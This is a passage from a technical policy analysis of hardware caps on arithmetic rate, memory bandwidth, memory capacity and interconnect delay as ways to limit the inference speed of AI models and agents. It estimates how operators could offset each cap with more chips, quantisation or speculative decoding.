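| SRAM bandwidth | Decode on SRAM chips, almost everything on a GPU | Very little, unless the cap covers only SRAM that holds weights | Any processor, if the definition is broad |
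| Memory capacity | Throughput when weights fill most of the memory, training of large models | Decode for one user | Databases, large simulations |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Training, throughput on many chips | Decode for one user | Supercomputing |
| Interconnect delay | Decode for one user on several chips | Work on a single chip, throughput | Simulations that exchange many small messages |

### Arithmetic rate

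A cap on FLOP/s slows training and prefill almost in proportion, but an agent with its own H100 generates text at nearly full speed until the cap falls to between 4 and 8 percent of the chip's peak. Davies and colleagues find the same pattern with LIMINAL, their model for calculating decode speed on existing and hypothetical chips. With small batches, decode used at most 1 percent of the available matrix arithmetic in both the DRAM and SRAM designs. Arithmetic limited speed in only a few cases, such as DeepSeek-V3 with a large batch and short contexts.

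A FLOP/s cap could be less effective on future chips. Ma and Patterson recommend stacking memory and processor vertically, which gives a short, wide connection between them but makes the stack hard to cool. One remedy they suggest is to run the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. Such a chip could stay within a strict FLOP/s limit and still read its memory very fast. The RPU, Adiletta and colleagues' decode chip, also gets its advantage from memory. In simulation, its throughput was up to 18.6 times that of an H100 system with the same power limit.

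An arithmetic cap also covers products bought for purposes other than AI. *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, from the Washington think-tank CNAS, warns that export limits based only on computing power could cover the graphics processors in gaming computers. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the existing export thresholds cover CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, which the US government did not list among the intended targets. It adds that manufacturers often don't publish the relevant arithmetic measure for CPUs, so checking compliance would take some work.

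### DRAM bandwidth

For the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, every 70 GB per second of bandwidth allows one token per second for a single user, so DRAM bandwidth is the most direct control on single-stream speed. Bandwidth has a much smaller effect on prefill, where a simulated 40 percent cut added only 17 percent to prefill time. Like prefill, training processes many tokens at once, so a moderate bandwidth cut should also slow it less than proportionally.

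But some CPUs also have fast memory. AMD (2026) lists 1.6 TB per second for its newest server CPU, "Venice", enough for 23 tokens per second from this model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*, the Chinese machine uses CPUs with memory bandwidth of up to 4 TB per second, the same as the H20's. Fujitsu's processor for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has a similar memory design. Weather and fluid simulations often perform few operations per byte, so they need this bandwidth for the same reason decode does.

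A throttle could avoid some of this harm by acting only when a detector recognises a language model, as in the design by Ma, Forzani and colleagues. A permanent cap would also slow the simulations.

A cap that covers only DRAM could also miss model weights stored in flash. Ma and Patterson describe High Bandwidth Flash, a proposed memory made from stacks of the flash chips used in storage drives. They estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB and read 1,638 GB per second. A single stack could therefore store the 70-billion-weight model and read its weights fast enough for 23 tokens per second, and eight stacks could support about 187. Flash wears out when software rewrites it often, so the KV cache would stay in DRAM, but the weights could move to flash because they don't change during inference.

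Processing-in-memory raises a similar problem because it puts small processors on the memory dies, so data can reach an arithmetic unit without crossing the connection that a regulator would measure. This is a smaller risk for now, because Ma and Patterson doubt that the design suits language models in data centres. Their reason is that the software would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. A safer definition would count the bytes per second that arithmetic units can receive from any memory that stores weights, whatever its type or location.

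### SRAM bandwidth

That definition would include Groq and Cerebras chips, but a regulator would have to distinguish their SRAM from the SRAM in every other processor. A GPU passes the numbers it multiplies from HBM through SRAM to the arithmetic units. Capping that traffic would slow graphics, training and prefill along with decode.

A threshold on SRAM size per chip doesn't separate chips that use SRAM as a cache from chips that use it to hold weights. AMD's MI300X, a GPU with HBM, has 256 MB of SRAM in its largest cache, according to Zhang and colleagues. A first-generation Groq chip has slightly less, about 230 MB, but holds weights in it and reads it at up to 80 TB per second.

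The difference is clearer for whole systems. Eight MI300X chips have about 2 GB of this cache between them, far too little for a large model. According to Nvidia, a tray of eight Groq 3 chips has 4 GB of SRAM, and a rack of 32 trays has 128 GB. A rule could count SRAM bandwidth only where linked chips have enough SRAM to hold, say, 10 GB of weights. Systems below that threshold could still run small models from SRAM, and a manufacturer could sell smaller systems that buyers later connect.

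### Memory capacity

Less memory means fewer KV caches and therefore smaller batches, so a cap on capacity looks like a natural way to limit throughput. It's often a weak one. If a system with memory C holds weights of size W and fills the rest with caches of size K, it serves (C − W) ÷ K requests and needs C ÷ M seconds to read everything at bandwidth M. When memory bandwidth sets the speed, dividing the first by the second gives:

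> largest throughput = (M ÷ K) × (1 − W ÷ C)

Once the memory is much larger than the weights, adding or removing some of it has little effect on total output. LIMINAL's standard system has eight chips, each with 96 GB of memory and 4 TB per second of bandwidth. Davies and colleagues calculate that it can generate 48,000 tokens per second from Llama 3 70B with 4,000-token contexts, at 43 tokens per second for each user. By the formula, halving the memory would reduce total output by only about a tenth. The system would serve fewer users, but each user's speed would nearly double because every step would read half as many bytes.

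A capacity cap is effective when the weights take up most of the memory. An H100 holding 70 GB of weights has only 10 GB left for caches, so removing 5 GB would halve the batch. Larger models may not fit at all. In *Serving Intelligence*, a talk based on LIMINAL, Sankaralingam says Kimi K2 needs 970 GB to serve one user with a 128,000-token context, which is more than the standard eight-chip system has.

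If a rule limited the memory on each chip, an operator would respond by spreading the model over more chips, which can make a single stream faster. With H100s limited to 40 GB each, for example, the 70-billion-weight model would need two chips, and together they would read it in half the time one unrestricted chip takes.

### Why more chips can mean more speed

With tensor parallelism, the chips read separate parts of the weights at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. Eight H100s can read the 70-billion-weight model in 2.6 ms, compared with 20.9 ms for one. A throttle that halved each chip's bandwidth would therefore have little effect on an operator who could connect twice as many chips.

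Splitting a model by layers, called pipeline parallelism, raises throughput and lets a large model fit, but it doesn't speed up a single stream. One chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the following ones, and each token passes through the chips in turn. While one chip processes a user's token, the others can only process other users' tokens.

Tensor parallelism adds a delay because each chip calculates only part of a result, and the chips usually have to combine the parts twice in every layer. For a model with 80 layers, that makes 160 exchanges per token. The next table adds this delay to the reading time for one user, leaving out arithmetic and the KV cache.

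| H100s sharing the model | Tokens per second at 33 µs per exchange | At 10 µs | At 1.5 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 127 | 237 | 351 |
| 32 | 169 | 444 | 1,120 |
| 128 | 184 | 567 | 2,480 |

If each exchange between chips adds a delay of 33 microseconds (µs), going from 8 chips to 128 raises the speed by less than 50%. Liu measured that delay on his 16 H20s, where exchanges take up 4.0 of the 4.9 ms spent on each token. Even with unlimited bandwidth, these exchanges would keep that system below 250 tokens per second.

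Liu found almost the same delay within a server, 32.7 µs, as between servers, so distance explains very little of it. Because better software can cut the delay to about 10 µs, a regulator can't rely on slow exchanges to limit inference speed.

LIMINAL assumes much faster hardware. It counts three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 µs on systems with fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 µs on larger ones. For Llama 3 70B, Davies and colleagues get 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128. Going from 8 chips to 128 makes inference only 4.2 times as fast, because on 128 chips the exchanges take 0.36 ms per token, while reading from memory takes 0.13 ms. They conclude that exchanges must take around 1 µs for extra bandwidth to be useful, and that increases beyond four times HBM3's bandwidth bring diminishing returns.

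The paper's figures for DeepSeek-V3 need correcting. It gives 52 tokens per second on 8 chips and about 660 on 128, while Sankaralingam's slides give 522 and 2,400. The lower figures fit a system that reads every expert for every token, but with a single user the system reads only the experts each token uses, which fits the higher figures. So the paper's conclusion that no HBM3 system can reach 1,000 tokens per second with this model no longer holds.

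A bandwidth throttle is therefore weakest against the largest systems. At 10 µs per exchange, halving every chip's bandwidth would cut one user's speed by 38 percent on 8 H100s, but by only 8 percent on 128 H100s.

### Interconnect bandwidth and delay

A cap on interconnect bandwidth would barely slow a single stream. By Liu's formula, each H20 sends about 3.3 MB per token when it serves one request, which takes less than 0.1 ms at the speed he measured. With 64 requests, the traffic takes 4.9 ms. The cap would therefore slow large batches, and it would slow training even more, because training sends much larger messages. Ma and Patterson note that designers of supercomputer networks for training prioritized bandwidth far more than low latency, but that latency matters more for inference.

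A minimum delay for each exchange would limit the speed of a single stream instead. If every exchange took at least 125 µs, the 160 exchanges for each token would take at least 20 ms, so one user of the 70-billion-weight model could get at most 50 tokens per second, however many chips were used. The delay wouldn't affect work on a single chip. An operator who wanted throughput could switch to pipeline parallelism, which needs only one transfer between neighbouring chips instead of two exchanges in every layer.

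The delay would have to be long, especially for larger models. By LIMINAL's formula, Llama 3 405B would generate about 80 tokens per second on 8 chips with fast exchanges and about 220 on 128 chips with exchanges that take 10 µs, because the larger system's bandwidth more than makes up for its slower communication.

Long delays would also slow some other workloads. Suppose eight H100s train the 70-billion-weight model with tensor parallelism and process 8,192 tokens at once. Each chip then sends about 235 MB per exchange, which takes roughly 0.5 ms, so an extra 125 µs would lengthen communication by about a quarter. Simulations that send many small messages would be slowed far more. Davies and colleagues mention Anton, a specialised computer for simulating molecules, whose chips can pass a message to a neighbour in 0.05 µs.

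### Would several parameters predict speed better?

Two chips with the same peak FLOP/s can decode at very different speeds, so a cap on peak FLOP/s alone is a poor limit on decode speed. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched through chip designs that comply with US export limits on TPP, performance density and device bandwidth (the speed of links to other devices). The optimised designs improved decode by 27 percent and prefill by 4 percent over a baseline chip that also complied.

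That difference is what one would expect from the roofline model, because those limits restricted arithmetic and left memory largely unrestricted. Still, a 27 percent gain is modest compared with that from 4-bit weights, which can nearly double single-stream speed on the same chip.

Ning and Wentzlaff also compared how widely performance varied among chip designs when a rule used theoretical arithmetic speed alone and when it also constrained features of the architecture. Adding the architectural constraints narrowed the spread by a factor of 42.4 in the best case. The designs were modelled, but the result is good evidence that a regulator who specifies several parameters can better predict how fast a permitted chip will be.

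They propose using the same approach to protect gaming. A rule could define an architecture that runs games well but is inherently poor at AI, rather than rely on whether a manufacturer markets a chip for data centres. Chips with that architecture would be exempt from the throttle, so it would not need to detect what a gaming computer is doing.

### A joint cap for the 70-billion-weight model

Suppose a regulator wants one H100 running this model to give no user more than 20 tokens per second and to generate no more than 500 in total. With 8-bit weights, the two targets translate directly into two limits:

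- Memory bandwidth: 20 × 70 GB = 1.4 TB per second, or 42 percent of the H100's.
- Arithmetic: 500 × 140 billion operations = 70 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.5 percent of its 8-bit peak.

Without key-value caches to read, the chip would reach both its bandwidth and arithmetic limits at 25 concurrent requests. With 4,000-token contexts, it needs about 33 requests to reach the arithmetic limit of 500 tokens per second, and the weights and caches then take up 91 GB. An 80 GB H100 has room for only 15 such requests, so it would generate at most about 260 tokens per second. The arithmetic limit would affect such a chip mainly during prefill, when a 4,000-token prompt would take 8 seconds to process.

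The arithmetic limit applies to every token the chip processes, including those in prompts. The coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' data sent 12.5 new input tokens for each output token they received, so a chip serving them could generate at most 37 output tokens per second in total. A single agent using the chip alone would average about 13 output tokens per second. For agents that read a lot, this cap is considerably stricter than one would expect from the regulator's targets.

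It is much looser for agents that mostly write. The next table shows what happens when an operator adapts. In that table, speculative decoding uses four drafted tokens, an acceptance probability of 0.8 and a draft model with a billion 8-bit weights.

| Setup under the joint cap | Most tokens per second for one user | Most tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 20 | 500 |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 40 | 500 |
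| 8-bit weights, speculative decoding | 64 | 330 |
| 4-bit weights, speculative decoding | 121 | 330 |
| 8-bit weights, eight chips, 10 µs per exchange | 127 | 500 |

Quantisation and speculative decoding together raise one user's speed sixfold without new hardware. Speculative decoding lowers the maximum throughput, but an operator can turn it off when many requests arrive. The arithmetic limit therefore still caps total output at 500 tokens per second, provided operations at every precision count equally. If the limit were stated in TPP, a chip that calculated twice as fast at 4 bits could generate 1,000 tokens per second.

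The regulator could plan for both adaptations and tighten the bandwidth limit. In each pass, the chip reads 35 GB for the large model and 4 GB for the drafts, and it produces 3.4 tokens on average. To hold output to 20 tokens per second, the regulator would have to limit bandwidth to about 230 GB per second. AMD's new server CPU has seven times that bandwidth, and even the small L4 GPU has 300 GB per second. Under this limit, a user who ran the model at 8 bits without drafting would get only about 3 tokens per second.

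The limits also fit only one model size. A dense model with 8 billion weights would generate up to 175 tokens per second under the original 1.4 TB per second cap. Hardware can count bytes and operations, but it can't measure the capability of the model that uses them. A regulator worried about small, fast agents would have to set the limits for the smallest model of concern and accept that large ones would become very slow.

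Connecting eight capped chips raises the speed as much as the two software changes together. The regulator could apply the 1.4 TB per second cap to the whole group instead of each chip, but large models need many chips to fit, and each would then get very little bandwidth. It could instead require a minimum delay of about 310 µs per exchange between chips, which would limit any number of chips to 20 tokens per second with ordinary decoding. Speculative decoding would weaken that limit too, because the chips exchange results for each pass rather than for each token. With 3.4 tokens per pass, the limit would rise to about 67 tokens per second.

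### Can existing GPUs run their memory more slowly?

A bandwidth throttle could lower the memory's clock speed, switch off some of the memory stacks, or make the memory controller hold back requests. There is little evidence on how real GPUs would respond. The clock experiments on the H200 and other GPUs slowed the cores and left the memory at full speed, and Ma, Forzani and colleagues tested their throttle only in a simulator.

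HBM can run below its maximum speed. The H100's five stacks have a total bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, or 670 GB per second each, which is 82 percent of the 819 GB per second that Ma and Patterson list for HBM3. However, Nvidia chose this speed for the product, so the example doesn't show that anyone could safely lower it much further on a chip already in use.

Switching off one of a chip's memory stacks would reduce its memory capacity as well as its bandwidth. An H100 with four working stacks would have 64 GB of memory and could no longer hold the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits. The operator would need a second chip, and the two together would read the weights faster than one unthrottled H100.

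A limit in a manufacturer's settings can be unreliable. AMD's RX 7900 GRE, a consumer graphics card, let owners raise the memory clock only slightly. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #limitations* suggests that AMD probably did this to keep the card's power draw close to that of a cheaper model. After complaints online, AMD called the limited range a bug. This limit restricted how far owners could speed memory up and did not slow it down, but a throttle that used the same kind of limit would also depend on the manufacturer's willingness to keep it.

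Tests on real hardware would also have to use fast software. In Chen's experiment, reading from memory accounts for only 4.6 of the 11.8 ms per token on an H100. If the rest stayed the same, halving the memory speed would make each token take only 39 percent longer. Doubling the time per token would require cutting memory speed to 28 percent of its original value, and that setting would slow a system that spent nearly all its time reading from memory by a factor of about 3.6.
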